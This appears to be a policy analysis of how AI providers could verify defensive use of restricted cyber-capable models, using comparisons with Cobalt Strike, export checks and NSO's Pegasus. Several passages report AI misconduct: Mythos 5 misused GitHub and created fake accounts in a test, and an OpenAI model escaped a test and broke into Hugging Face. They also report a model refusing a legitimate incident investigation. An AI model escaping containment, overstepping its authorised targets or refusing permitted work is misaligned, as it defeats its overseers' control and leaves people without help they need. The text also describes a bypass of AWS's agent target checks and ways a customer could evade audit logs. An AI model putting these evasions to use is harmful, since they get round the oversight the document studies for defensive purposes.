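*Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (Harrison, 2026) announced a new version that works like the previous one but does not accept its licences. Honest customers had to wait for new licences. A thief who already had the old version and a valid licence file might still have been able to use it, because the software checks a file on the user's own computer and does not check with Fortra that the licence is still good. A server already running when the file expires keeps working for 14 more days, and cracked copies run without a valid licence.

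The provider of a hosted model is in a much stronger position, as the table shows. The last column covers models that run on a customer's isolated network, such as the Pentagon's classified systems.

| | Cobalt Strike | Hosted model | Model on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider see the targets? | No | Sometimes, if it can examine the prompts | No |
| How fast can it end a customer's access? | Often only when the licence file expires | At once | It cannot, without the customer's help |
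| What could link an attack to a customer? | Customer number, unless someone has changed it | Account records and any stored outputs | The customer's own logs |

The difference matters most for secret resale. Conti's helper only had to hand over the software once, but a company that bought access to a hosted model for a criminal group would have to keep sharing its logins or passing on the group's requests, giving the provider another chance to notice with each request. If the provider did notice, the group would lose the model that day, without a court order or cooperation from internet providers in 27 countries.

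That advantage depends on the model staying on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it on their own computers. The provider could not switch that copy off, just as Fortra cannot switch off a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. Suspending an account also leaves the customer with any exploits they have already saved.

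## Government end-use checks on arms, chips and spyware

Fortra can refuse a buyer but has no power to inspect one. The US government can do both when an American company exports weapons or sensitive technology. It can require a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what, send an officer to look at them after delivery, and fine or prosecute people who break the rules. For some weapons, the buyer's promise is close to a claim of defensive use. Unless an agreement sets other terms, foreign governments that receive American arms may use them only for a few purposes, including internal security and "legitimate self-defense".

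### How a check works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, describes how BIS checks a foreign buyer:

1. An analyst searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky buyers and shipments.
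2. BIS tells the foreign government or the company that a check is coming, and arranges a visit.
3. An officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The analyst recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the analyst puts the buyer on a watch list and may open an investigation.

A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the export rules. An unfavourable one means the officer found signs of a breach, such as goods that had gone to somebody else. The rating is "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or had no office at the address it gave.

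The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit a buyer before it grants a licence, to establish that the buyer is genuine, or after the goods arrive. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before a licensing decision. BIS handles about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it decides nearly all of them without a visit.

### What the checks find

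The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons that private companies export under its licences. The table compares its latest results with those published by BIS and its auditors.

| | Period (fiscal years) | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | 2025 | Over 390 begun, over 350 closed | 27% of closed cases | No separate figure |
| BIS, all countries | 2025 | 1,840 | Not in the annual report | Not in the annual report |
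| BIS, related to Russia and Belarus | 2022–23 | 676 | 6% | 14% |

Blue Lantern's buyers look much worse than BIS's, partly because the two programmes label results differently. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the buyer's refusal to cooperate as the most common reason for an unfavourable result. BIS would call such a case unverified. BIS's two bad ratings add up to about 20%. Neither programme's figure estimates how often buyers in general break the rules, because officials choose the cases that worry them.

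Refusals accounted for 55 of Blue Lantern's bad results, and damaging information about the buyer, or doubts about its reliability, for 29. In 20 cases officials could not confirm the order or the delivery, in nine they could not confirm that the buyer existed, and in five the buyer had no secure storage. These are all problems with who the buyer was or where the goods were, except that some of the damaging information may have concerned misuse.

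The penalties show a similar pattern. BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The cases it singles out include a $95 million penalty on the design-software company Cadence and, in early 2026, a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment. Both companies had exported to buyers on a government blacklist, which BIS could prove without finding out what the buyers did with the goods.

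### Staff and follow-up

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Such officers carried out about 88% of that year's checks. If there were 12 of them all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the bureau's 2027 budget request would raise the number of officers from 25 to more than 65.

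Other officials do some of the checks, and their duties can conflict. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that trade-promotion staff might help a foreign firearms distributor buy American products and later have to inspect the same distributor. An AI company that investigates a paying customer has a similar conflict.

More officers would not fix everything the auditors found. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved on exports to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports, although many of those exports were presumably harmless. BIS managers learned from the auditors that the bureau had left 99 of the checks open for months or years and had never carried out 23 of them.

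In the Russia and Belarus audit, supporting records were missing from BIS's system for 111 of 157 checks. When the auditors asked, staff found documents for most of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Seven of the 38 unfavourable results led to no investigation. One buyer whose check BIS could not complete went on the watch list 706 days after the case closed. The auditors concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improved compliance.

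### Counting missiles

The Defense Department runs a programme called Golden Sentry to monitor the arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. For the most sensitive items, officials visit once a year, check serial numbers against a list and inspect the storage. One official told auditors that he always examined the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, checked the missile for tampering. Another team found that some night-vision devices had disappeared.

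These inspections are good at finding lost or stolen weapons but do much less to show what a government did with a weapon it still has. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) repeats a 2022 finding that the monitoring was "not designed to identify purpose violations", meaning uses that the agreement does not allow. An inspector could find a helicopter in its hangar, with the right serial number, even if it had fired on protesters a month earlier. In September 2024 the Defense Department was still working with the State Department to arrange a study of the problem.

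By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations. Its staff abroad had found many of them. It or the State Department had learned of 12 others from the press or social media, 15 from the foreign governments themselves, and two from intelligence.

The State Department investigates these incidents, but it had recorded no findings for 43 of the 105 closed cases. In one open case, somebody had reported in 2020 that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. The official responsible did not remember the case when GAO asked in 2025. GAO also examined 12 incidents involving 12 countries and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries during the investigations.

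Under the law, a country that substantially violates its agreement can lose access to further arms. The department has sometimes acted, in one case pausing aid and redirecting millions of dollars. But since 2019 it had reported only three violations to Congress.

In one of the 12 incidents, a country might have used an aircraft for a purpose the United States had not authorised. The State Department decided that this was not a violation, because the agreement had not clearly limited how the country could use the aircraft. Similarly, if a restricted model's terms allow "defensive security work" without defining it, a customer that probes a competitor's network to "understand the threat" could argue that it complied.

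### What a chip seller can verify

Chips resemble restricted models more closely than missiles do, because the same chip can train a model to design medicines or weapons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) assesses ten methods that governments or companies could adopt within about a year to check exports of AI chips. It gives its top rating for effectiveness to three of the six methods for checking a chip's location, but to neither of the two for checking its use.

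A chip's location is easier to check than its use because distance delays signals and shipments. A server at a known place can send a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. An inspector can also demand that the owner send a particular chip to a US embassy within 48 hours, which is hard to do if the chip is in another country.

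Even these methods can fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. According to the indictment, the group prepared for inspections by setting up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An officer who only checked serial numbers against a list could have given the site a favourable rating.

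Avellar and Grunewald treat end-use verification by companies that sell chips directly to users as "primarily a pre-sale screening function", because the main aim at this stage is to keep chips away from prohibited users, such as bioweapons developers and military intelligence agencies. Sellers mainly compare the buyer's declared use with its business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips, for example, would raise questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low in effectiveness, because a moderately capable buyer could set up or acquire a company whose business fits the order.

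Another reason to screen before the sale is that the seller loses its best source of information afterwards. A chip maker normally cannot see what its chips are computing in somebody else's data centre.

A cloud company that rents out chips keeps more control. It could calculate each customer's total computing work by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time. If a customer ran 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at 40% of that speed for 30 days, the total would be about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a medium rating. It would expose a customer that exceeded a limit, but it could not distinguish work on a vaccine from work on a pathogen. They also warn that some of the most dangerous uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

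The provider of a hosted model can also examine requests, but much of its vetting is the same check that the paper rates as low, comparing an organisation's declared use with its line of business.

### What NSO Group said it could see

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that an operator can install on a phone remotely, in some versions without the owner doing anything. NSO marketed Pegasus as a tool against crime and terrorism and said it licensed it only to governments. NSO therefore knew who its customers were, and the important promise was about whom they would spy on.

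NSO said it did not operate Pegasus for its customers and could not see whom they targeted. If it received a credible complaint, it could demand the customer's logs and shut down the system. In its first transparency report, in 2021, NSO said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, but it did not name them. According to court documents that became public in November 2024, it had disconnected ten.

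These terminations are evidence that NSO sometimes enforced its terms. But under the arrangement it described, someone else usually had to notice the abuse first. NSO may also have been able to see more of its customers' activity than it said. In the same court documents, WhatsApp's lawyers cited testimony that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

### What researchers found on victims' phones

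In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, instead of opening the links. Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout found that the links would have used three zero-days in the iPhone's software to install Pegasus.

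In 2021 Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list that journalists connected with NSO's customers. It found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. The researchers searched the phones' records for programs and web addresses they had linked to NSO's Pegasus spyware in earlier cases. NSO disputed what the list was and denied much of the reporting based on it.

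A victim's phone is valuable evidence because traces on it can identify the spyware, and the owner's identity can suggest why it was used. A government might have had a lawful reason to spy on a particular journalist, but it would be hard to explain a long series of journalists, lawyers and activists as targets of a campaign against terrorism. The owner also has no reason to protect the government that bought the spyware, unlike that government's own security staff.

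The phones cannot show how common abuse was, because most targets probably never found out. Mansoor did because he was suspicious and knew whom to ask. The traces also don't always identify the government responsible. Still, they revealed cases that NSO had either missed in its own monitoring or not made public.

### What the WhatsApp case established

WhatsApp's owner sued NSO in October 2019, accusing it of using WhatsApp's servers without permission to put Pegasus on users' phones. NSO claimed immunity as an agent of foreign governments. An appeals court rejected that claim in 2021, in what the judge called an "easy case", according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). Licensing spyware to governments and providing technical support did not entitle NSO to the governments' immunity.

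According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), the trial court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024 on claims under federal and Californian computer-misuse law and WhatsApp's terms of service, and a jury awarded damages in 2025. Al Jazeera's *USA* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the award from $168 million to about $4 million. The case established that NSO had no right to use WhatsApp's systems in this way, but the court did not have to decide which of the roughly 1,400 targets a government might lawfully have investigated.

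NSO warned that the order could "force NSO out of business" and appealed in November 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) shows that the two sides were still filing arguments in August 2026, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

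In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the order. Muncaster (2026), in *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts*, writes that WhatsApp did so after users reported suspicious messages, so the targets again helped with the discovery. A Meta investigator then identified 23 new accounts that resembled ones NSO had used for testing.

Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October. WhatsApp had withheld details of how the investigator linked the accounts to NSO, because spyware companies could use those details to avoid detection, according to Smalley (2026) in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. Without them, the judge did not find the evidence "clear and convincing", and said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk". Apple had dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information. Natalia Krapiva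 of the digital rights group Access Now said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

Krapiva's worry is reasonable, but so is the judge's reluctance to punish a company on evidence it could not properly challenge. An AI provider can suspend a customer without going to court, so it can act on evidence it would rather keep secret. But if the customer sued, or the provider wanted to convince the public, the provider might have to reveal how its classifiers work or fail to prove its case.

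### Outside evidence of an AI model's misuse

After an AI-assisted break-in, the choice of victim could still suggest the purpose, but the tool would often be harder to identify than it was for Amnesty. An exploit that a model wrote runs on the victim's server as ordinary code, and may contain nothing to show that a model was involved, let alone which company's model or which customer's account.

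The other half may be in the provider's records, but the victim would have to find the intrusion and bring the attacker's code to the right provider before it deletes the matching output. If the customer held the logs, the provider would also need the customer's help or a system that could search them.

Autonomous agents may leave more traces for outsiders to find, as Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts and public arguments during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Researchers could also set up decoy servers containing instructions that a person would ignore but an AI agent might follow. A visitor that obeyed them would probably be an agent, but this would not identify its owner.

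None of this helps if a customer finds flaws and keeps them for later, because there is no victim yet.

AI providers depend less on evidence from victims than NSO said it did, at least when they host the model and can examine the prompts. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 from activity on its own service. Evidence from victims matters most when the provider can see little of how the model is used, as on an intelligence agency's isolated networks. However, the targets of such agencies are among the least likely to notice an intrusion or to publish what they find.

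## Proposals for verifying defensive use of AI models

In May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a plan for "differential access", which means getting strong AI models to defenders before attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the plan, point out that it suggested small coalitions with companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike, both of which became Glasswing partners.

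Under the plan, developers would promote weaker models to everyone, offer stronger ones to vetted defenders in tiers, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few. In the strictest version, customers would have no direct access to the model. A government or developer would run it and test systems by attacking them at their owners' request. That would largely remove the need to trust customers, but somebody would have to check the operator, and one operator could test only a limited number of systems.

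An applicant would describe its planned use and list the staff involved. The developer would check the applicant's legal status and security, and perhaps the backgrounds of its staff. An outside body could run these checks instead, which would help if the applicant competed with the developer. Approved users would log in with hardware security keys or, for the most dangerous models, from terminals in a controlled building. They would have to requalify regularly, or would lose access after finishing a named task, such as finding and patching the zero-days in one piece of software.

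Anthropic and OpenAI now do much of this, but their published terms do not appear to tie access to a single task. Doing so would make checking easier. If a payments company has six weeks to search one program for vulnerabilities, the provider knows what nearly every prompt should be about, and a session on a hotel chain's booking system would stand out. Access that expires also limits the harm if the company changes its purpose or loses control of a login. However, renewing access would mean repeated paperwork, mainly for red teams that test all year, and a customer could still copy out its findings on the last day.

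The plan gave less detail on how to check a customer's targets, permissions and findings. Testing companies, researchers and security practitioners have since described mechanisms that could help. Some are already in commercial products, and others would have to come from neighbouring fields.

| Mechanism | What it could establish | Who would run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of control | The customer controls the target | Provider or testing platform | Small for a customer's own systems, larger for clients' |
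| Signed permission | The owner agreed to this test | Owner signs, provider's software checks | Every owner needs a signing key |
| Network restriction | The agent reached only approved targets | Customer, or the company hosting the agent | Set-up, and tests that stop when the list is incomplete |
| Independent audit | Owners agreed, and findings reached those who could fix them | Outside firm or public body | Skilled staff, and another party that sees secrets |
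| Protected reporting | Misuse that looks normal in the logs | Provider, auditor or regulator | Rewards, legal protection and false tips |
| Sharing of removals | Another provider has already removed the customer | Providers together | Legal risk, and harm to honest customers |

### Proof of control over the target

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an AI agent for penetration testing that attacks only domains the customer has verified. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes the usual methods. AWS generates a unique token, and the customer adds it either to the domain's record in DNS, the internet's address directory, or to a file on the web server. Normally, only someone who controls the domain or the server can do this. The check takes little effort, and only one click if the customer registered the domain through the same AWS account.

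A check like this would have resolved OpenAI's live website example, where the model could not verify whether the user owned the target. It would also work for a client's website, because the client could add the token for its tester, and doing so would be fairly good evidence of consent.

Checks that users own the websites they target can fail. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, reports that the researcher Richard Fan got past AWS's ownership check by manipulating DNS records, and AWS's AI penetration-testing agent then tested websites he did not control. IANS recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action, and stopping the agent if the DNS records change.

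AWS's rules also leave gaps that can be exploited without tricking the check. A customer who verifies a domain can test all its subdomains, but one of these may lead to a server that another company runs, such as an outside help desk. Customers who have permission but cannot complete the check can ask AWS for a manual exception, explaining why they are authorised. Unless AWS asks the owner, this is self-attestation. An intruder who has already taken over a web server could also pass the check by adding the file, because the check only establishes control of the server, not permission to test it.

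A provider could check that a customer controls a code repository by asking them to add a token to it. This would show that the customer can fix whatever the model finds. Requiring this check of every customer would be a mistake, because outsiders do a lot of useful research on code they do not maintain. For example, Anthropic did not control OpenBSD's code when it found a 27-year-old flaw in it.

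### Signed permission from the owner

A tester with a known identity and general authority may still not be allowed to take a particular action. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that permission also depends on the target, the circumstances, the policy in force and the time. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that "each test is authorized in advance", but this confirmation includes none of these details.

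The owner of a system could issue a digital permission that lists the tester, the permitted addresses and actions, and the start and end dates, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the owner had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since. The provider's software could check the permission before the model helped with an attack, without the provider's staff reading it. Permission to test a bank's website on 3 March would not cover its payroll system, or the website on 4 March.

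The permission should also cover what the agent may do with the data it finds. XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, recommends specifying whether the agent may view, store or copy this data, and when the tester must delete it. In Fan's tests, AWS's agent included users' passwords in its findings, so even an authorised test can produce a report that an attacker could use.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a stricter design, intended for agents in general, that gives the agent no standing permission. The agent proposes an action, independent evaluators examine a recorded proof that the action is allowed, and the agent then receives a temporary identity limited to that action. A penetration test can involve thousands of actions, so most of the evaluators would have to be software, and that software would need an accurate list of targets.

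The weak point of any signature is the link between the key and its owner. A dishonest tester could create a key, call it the hospital's and sign its own permission. The hospital could prevent this by publishing its public key in its domain's DNS record, which would combine the signature with proof that the signer controls the domain. This would be a lot of work for a small clinic that hires a tester once a year. It also wouldn't stop someone from copying an exploit out of the model and running it by hand.

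### Keeping the agent on approved targets

An agent with valid permission can still go beyond it. In *AI Pentesting*, Shah gives the example of an agent that is supposed to test a practice copy of a website but follows a link to the real one. His company, Aikido, which sells AI penetration testing, wants every such tool to inspect each outgoing request and block any to a target that isn't on an approved list.

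Tests often need outside services too. AWS therefore keeps a separate list of sites that its agent may visit but not test, such as the login and payment services a web application uses. The misuse of GitHub in the UK AI Security Institute's test showed that such a list has to limit what the agent does on each site as well as which sites it visits.

The list's usefulness as a check depends on who controls it. A filter run by the customer can prevent honest mistakes, but a dishonest customer can add any address. If the provider or testing platform hosts the agent, as AWS does, it can refuse to add a target until the customer has proved that it controls the target or supplied signed permission. Customers may dislike this arrangement because the host sees more of their systems. It would still be the strongest of these checks on agents, because it stops an unauthorised attack instead of recording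 it.

The security specialist George Gerchow, quoted by IANS, says such controls belong outside the model, "where it cannot talk its way past them". Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its victims were part of the exercise, which supports his view.

### An auditor with access to the logs

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes governance mechanisms including a platform that links each request to a verified account and opens its logs to auditors or regulators under documented procedures. These outside bodies can then choose which customers to examine, so the checks do not depend on the provider's willingness to investigate its paying customers.

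An auditor could pick tests at random, ask the customer for each authorisation, and phone the system's owner to confirm it, since the customer could forge a document. If a customer ran 200 tests, ten of them without permission, an auditor who checked 20 would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Checking 50 would raise that to about 95%.

The auditor would have to visit often. *Beyond Training* lists a default retention period of 30 days at OpenAI, and 60 days on Google's cloud for a group of models that includes Claude Mythos. An annual visit would therefore cover a sixth of the year at best, unless the customer kept its own records for longer. If the customer held the only copy, the auditor would also need proof that it was complete.

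*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce a ban on certain AI research, but several of its mechanisms would also help verify defensive use. One is the use of resident inspectors, whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. This might be reasonable for a few organisations with the least restricted models, but it would be absurd for a testing firm with three employees.

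Scher also suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. The same method could protect clients' secrets during an audit of prompts. Inspectors would still need assurance that the AI had reviewed all the material, which hardware attestation might partly provide.

The main obstacles to auditing are paying for it and keeping its findings secret. An auditor that the customer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for providers to fund audits from the fees they charge. An auditor that examined many customers would accumulate details of unfixed flaws. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, already calls for the US government's access agreements to protect such data when it concerns federal networks.

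### Tips from employees and warnings between providers

Some misuse looks normal in the logs. If a testing firm secretly sells its findings to a foreign government, the best evidence may come from an employee who has seen the contract. Scher's model for encouraging whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The SEC also offers them anonymity and protection from retaliation.

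An AI provider could set up a confidential channel for reporting misuse and pay rewards, but it could not protect an employee from dismissal or prosecution without help from the law. It also collects no fines, so it could not offer a share of them as a reward. The method works best in large organisations, where many people would have to keep the misuse secret, and less well in a firm of two partners, where both may be involved.

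Scher proposes a cheaper check, in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. This is still self-attestation, but a dishonest manager would have to persuade or deceive several colleagues instead of signing alone.

Providers could also warn each other when they remove a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have announced any arrangement for doing this, so a firm that loses access to one company's models might be able to apply to the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that both companies helped to found, says its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That agreement could be a basis for sharing warnings about removed customers.

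It is unclear whether that agreement covers removals. According to a presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, the "threats" category concerns unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. A vetted customer's misuse of its valid login may not fit that description. The Forum also has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

Sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. When OpenAI's faulty identity checks led it to withdraw access from individual users, an automatic warning could have locked the same people out of Anthropic's models. Each warning would need to come with a reason, some evidence and a way to appeal. In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees call for public rules that define misuse and its consequences in advance. Comcast may well want access itself, but common definitions would let one provider understand what it meant when another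 removed a user.

### Matching 200 findings to their fixes

An auditor would have to match the model's log against later reports and patches to establish what a customer does with the flaws it finds, because none of the checks on targets can establish this.

Suppose the log of one customer contains 200 flaws that the model found and confirmed within a year. The auditor looks for each one in reports to software maintainers and in the customer's own patches:

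- Reports to maintainers account for 170.
- Patches in the customer's own code account for 20.
- That leaves 200 − 170 − 20 = 10, or 5%, to explain.

The auditor asks about the ten. The customer shows that four were duplicates, two were harmless, one was in a client's private software and appears in the client's test report, and one is waiting for an engineer to confirm it. The two that remain unexplained do not prove misuse, but the auditor now has two transcripts to read instead of a year's worth.

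Real records can be incomplete or ambiguous. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity tried in June 2026 to match Anthropic's published findings to public records. The ledger gave a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw, for only 14 of them, although he found that the others had one too. The ledger also omitted a flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April, though it was on the company's dashboard by November. Some patches were older than Anthropic's reports, perhaps because somebody else had found the flaws first, as the company AISLE did with one in OpenSSL. A patch therefore shows that somebody dealt with a flaw, but not that the customer reported it.

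Anthropic already labels reports of flaws found by AI. If customers also put the finding's log number on each report, the auditor could look up most matches directly. Patches in a customer's own code are easy to confirm when the code is public. Lawfare reports, for example, that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after getting access to Mythos. To confirm patches in a bank's internal software, the auditor would have to see the private code.

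A large gap between confirmed and reported flaws can have innocent causes. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings, and that 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review, a difference of 4,147, or 69%. Some of these are duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the others yet. The simple test above would make Anthropic, which runs the programme, look far more suspicious than the imaginary customer. An auditor would do better to ask how long each flaw has gone unreported and why the customer reported some before others.

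The auditor should also examine the flaws that appear in both the log and the customer's reports. If the log shows that the model found a flaw on 1 March and the customer reported it on 20 May, the customer had 80 days to use or sell it.

### Dating a finding without revealing it

A customer may not want to give anybody a list of unpatched flaws. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, which would keep the contents secret but let others confirm later that the list existed by that date. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 such hashes in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, for documents describing flaws or exploits that they could not yet disclose. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

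Anthropic could not later substitute a different document, because finding two with the same hash would take about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> attempts. But the hash proves very little until the original is released, since, as Carlini and colleagues note, the hidden files "could be empty".

A provider could build the same method into its logging:

1. When the model confirms a flaw, the software writes a short record of it, adds a long random number and computes the hash.
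2. It sends only the hash to the auditor, who notes the date.
3. When the customer reports or patches the flaw, it gives the auditor the record and the random number.
4. The auditor computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

The random number stops anyone from guessing a likely description and testing whether it produces the hash. In the example, the auditor would receive 200 hashes during the year and see 190 of the records. It would know that ten flaws remained, but not what they were or which software they affected. A thief who broke into the auditor's systems would learn no more about those ten.

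The outside record of the date is essential. In Anthropic's public ledger, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider can rely only on the day it appeared.

These checks cover only what is logged. An engineer who finds a flaw by hand or with another company's model creates no record and no hash, so the customer would still appear to have accounted for every flaw. A dishonest customer could ask the restricted model which part of a program looks weakest, end the session before the model has confirmed anything, and finish the work elsewhere. The log would then contain questions about the program but no flaw for the customer to account for.

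### The case for wider access

Some critics oppose the access restrictions that these checks are meant to enforce. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy* (2026), Saxe argues for making the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He points out that there are far more defenders than attackers, and that defenders can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so he expects them to gain less from AI. He also thinks they will mostly avoid closed models, because a dedicated team would watch and block them.

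His point about numbers is a good one, since a vetting process that keeps out thousands of honest defenders does harm. His prediction about attackers has been less accurate. A state-sponsored group ran its espionage campaign through Claude Code, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in one year. Wider access would also make monitoring harder, because a million users would produce about 20,000 false flags at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

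OpenAI came close to Saxe's approach when it released GPT-5.5 to all its customers while Anthropic was restricting Mythos. But it relied on the model's safeguards to block dangerous requests, and asked security workers whose requests were blocked to verify their identity. So far, wide access to a strong model has meant more refusals for people who have not been vetted.

Bianco (2026) objects to those refusals in *The safety penalty*. He works at Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which is a Glasswing partner. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual AI model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model that will not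 refuse.

Bianco's objection is a strong argument against crude refusals but a much weaker one against checking. A team that analyses malware on its own machines attacks nobody, so it has no target to verify. Audits and reconciliation happen weeks after the work, so they don't delay it. Checks can also replace refusals, as in Anthropic's Red Team Access, where the classifiers blocked none of the test attacks. But an organisation has to get its approval before an emergency, because Anthropic aims to decide applications for even its quickest tier within two days, which is far too long during a break-in. The objection does apply to any design in which somebody must approve each action as it happens.

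### If a dishonest customer can switch models

Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can run them without a provider watching. In tests by Oathout and colleagues in September 2026, the most permissive open-weight model gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of prompts, far more than any closed frontier model.

That figure measures willingness more than skill. Each prompt was a single message, and an AI judge decided whether the answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. A model can give such answers and still be unable to find a new flaw in a well-protected system. Willingness is also easy to change, since attackers can remove the safety training from an open-weight model. The gap in ability matters more, and most estimates of it are under a year. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a lag of three to seven months for Chinese models behind American ones, while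 Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier.

If a dishonest institution moves its attacks to an open-weight model, the provider has forced it to use a weaker tool for some months. Ee and Kraprayoon defend restricted access on roughly these grounds, because it gives time for repairs. They accept that it divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes developers' claims about their models harder to verify. The extra time also helps little if nobody uses it. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

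Customers can also switch models, and a provider can at best establish how they used its own. An agency might defend its networks with Claude and attack other people's with another model, and it could still truthfully tell Anthropic that it uses Claude only for defence.

A customer could also use the restricted model to search for flaws in software that the customer has good reason to examine, then have an open-weight model write the exploit. Checks on domains, permissions and network traffic would not detect this, because the restricted model never attacked anything. Reconciliation might still expose the customer if the restricted model had confirmed the flaw. If the customer reported the flaw, the maintainer could fix it and the exploit would start to lose its value. Otherwise, it would stay on the list of flaws the customer had to explain.
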